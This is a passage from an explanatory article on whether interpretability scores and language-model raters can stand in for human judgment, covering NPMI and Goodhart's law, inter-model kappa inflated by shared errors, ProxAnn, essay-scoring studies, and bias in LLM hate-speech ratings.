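Zimmermann and colleagues hope developers will eventually train networks to score well on a measure like theirs, since "what we can measure at scale, we can optimize". Hoyle and colleagues ask whether NPMI is already subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

Part of the problem is that the highest of many scores can be high by chance. In their own experiment, Hoyle and colleagues tried 164 settings for each kind of topic model and kept the one with the highest NPMI. If all 164 had produced equally good topics and NPMI had differed only through random error, the highest score would still have been about 2.7 standard deviations above the average.

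Training directly on a score is riskier, because it favors any change that raises the score, even one that doesn't make the features clearer to people. Some neural topic models already come close to doing this, because they use word embeddings that reflect which words occur together. They could therefore produce topics with high NPMI that tell a reader little about the collection.

Dreyer and colleagues use their measures to compare training methods. Penalizing the total activity of a network's units improved all the measures. Randomly switching units off during training made one network's units clearer but more redundant, according to the measures. Only a new human study of the retrained networks would show whether people notice the improvements. The successful test with the 42 highest-scoring units doesn't show this, because the networks in that test had not been trained to raise the score.

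### Language models as raters

A language model can do a human rater's job of reading a definition and applying it to a text. Wang and colleagues relied on this when they used agreement between two language models to select features. On the five science and technology news features that require reading, the models had an average kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.39 for people. The models agreed more than the people did on four of the five.

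Shared errors can produce such a gap. Suppose a feature applies to half of all texts, and each of two models mislabels 20 percent of the texts. If their errors are independent, the kappa between them is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. If they make exactly the same errors, perhaps because both treat any mention of a law as an appeal to a statute, their kappa is 1, and the definition looks perfectly clear despite the errors. The gap could also arise because the models read more carefully than the human raters. Even then, people who see the feature in an explanation will disagree about what it covers.

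The gap disappeared for concepts from the rival Text Bottleneck Model. The average kappa was about 0.42 between models and 0.45 between people on science and technology news, and 0.18 and 0.27 on sarcasm. This is only weak reassurance, because the models hardly agreed on these concepts either. The two methods may differ because of how they select features. Wang and colleagues' method keeps features because two models agree on them, which favors features on which the models make the same mistakes. The Text Bottleneck Model has no such filter. The size of the gap is also uncertain because there were only five features.

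Other comparisons are more favorable to language models. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) tested them on a task that resembles a correlation across texts. People and language models each read seven documents and the top words from a learned topic, named the topic, and rated how well other documents fit that name. *ProxAnn* then compared each person's ratings with the other people's, and the language model's ratings with those same people's. On single documents, all but the weakest of six language models had a probability between 0.52 and 0.71 of matching the others at least as well as a randomly chosen person did. In ranking whole topics by quality, the larger language models did about as well as a single person, while NPMI was unrelated to the human ranking.

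Comparing both the person and the language model against the same group of raters avoids a common mistake. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) points out that a model may agree better with the average of two experts than the experts agree with each other, even if it is not a better rater than either. This can happen because the average is more reliable than one expert's ratings.

Results from other fields depend heavily on the model and the instructions. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviewed 65 studies and found many correlations between 0.50 and 0.80. Agreement varied widely, even within studies, and was stronger when the models had a detailed scoring guide. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) reports high correlations for ratings of metaphors, but the smaller models' ratings were unrelated to people's on two Italian datasets. In *Rubric-Based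 AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a language model could replace one human rater on 91 of 103 criteria for scoring students' answers. This is a best case, because a criterion counted if any one of many combinations of model and prompt raised the group's agreement.

High correlations can also hide systematic differences. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments, from whether the comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. They analyzed the answers with a model in which the log-odds of choosing one rating over the next lower one are

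θ − δ − α − τ,

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how much hatefulness the question requires, α is the rater's own threshold, and τ is the difficulty of that step on the scale. Separate analyses of the human and machine ratings put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

All nine language models had a lower threshold than the median person for rating comments as hateful, but they were generally less likely than expected to rate a comment as dehumanizing or as calling for violence or genocide. Every model also had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than for comments in general, which would distort a comparison of hostility toward different groups. Reversing the order of the questions raised most models' thresholds, and for one model it cut the odds of choosing the higher rating by nearly half.

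Language models can extend a set of human ratings to far more texts than people could read. Before relying on a model's ratings, a researcher should compare them with human ratings on a sample of the texts, separately for each feature and for any groups the study will compare.

### When people disagree

Most of these comparisons treat the average human rating as correct, but when raters split, the average may match nobody's reading, as with the April Fools' Day joke described earlier. Zhang and Çöltekin give another example, a comment objecting to men who call their girlfriends insulting names. Three people rated its offensiveness 0 and two rated it 2, apparently because some judged the words and others the writer's intention. Replacing "offensive" with two features, "contains insulting words" and "is meant to insult", may help, since people could agree on each while disagreeing about whether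 the comment is offensive.

Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict from a text how much its ratings would vary, but the predicted and observed variation correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.45. For the texts that divided raters most, with an opposition index close to 1, the models predicted about 0.4. Some of the disagreement probably depends on the raters' experiences and beliefs, which the text doesn't contain.

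A single language model can't reveal such a split either. Hoyle and colleagues acknowledge that *ProxAnn* replaces only one rater, although disagreement among several people is a strong sign of a poor topic. They ran each language model five times and averaged the answers, which makes the result more stable but doesn't reproduce the range of readings five people might have. Where opinions are likely to differ, researchers still need several people to rate each text, and should report how many chose each rating as well as the average.
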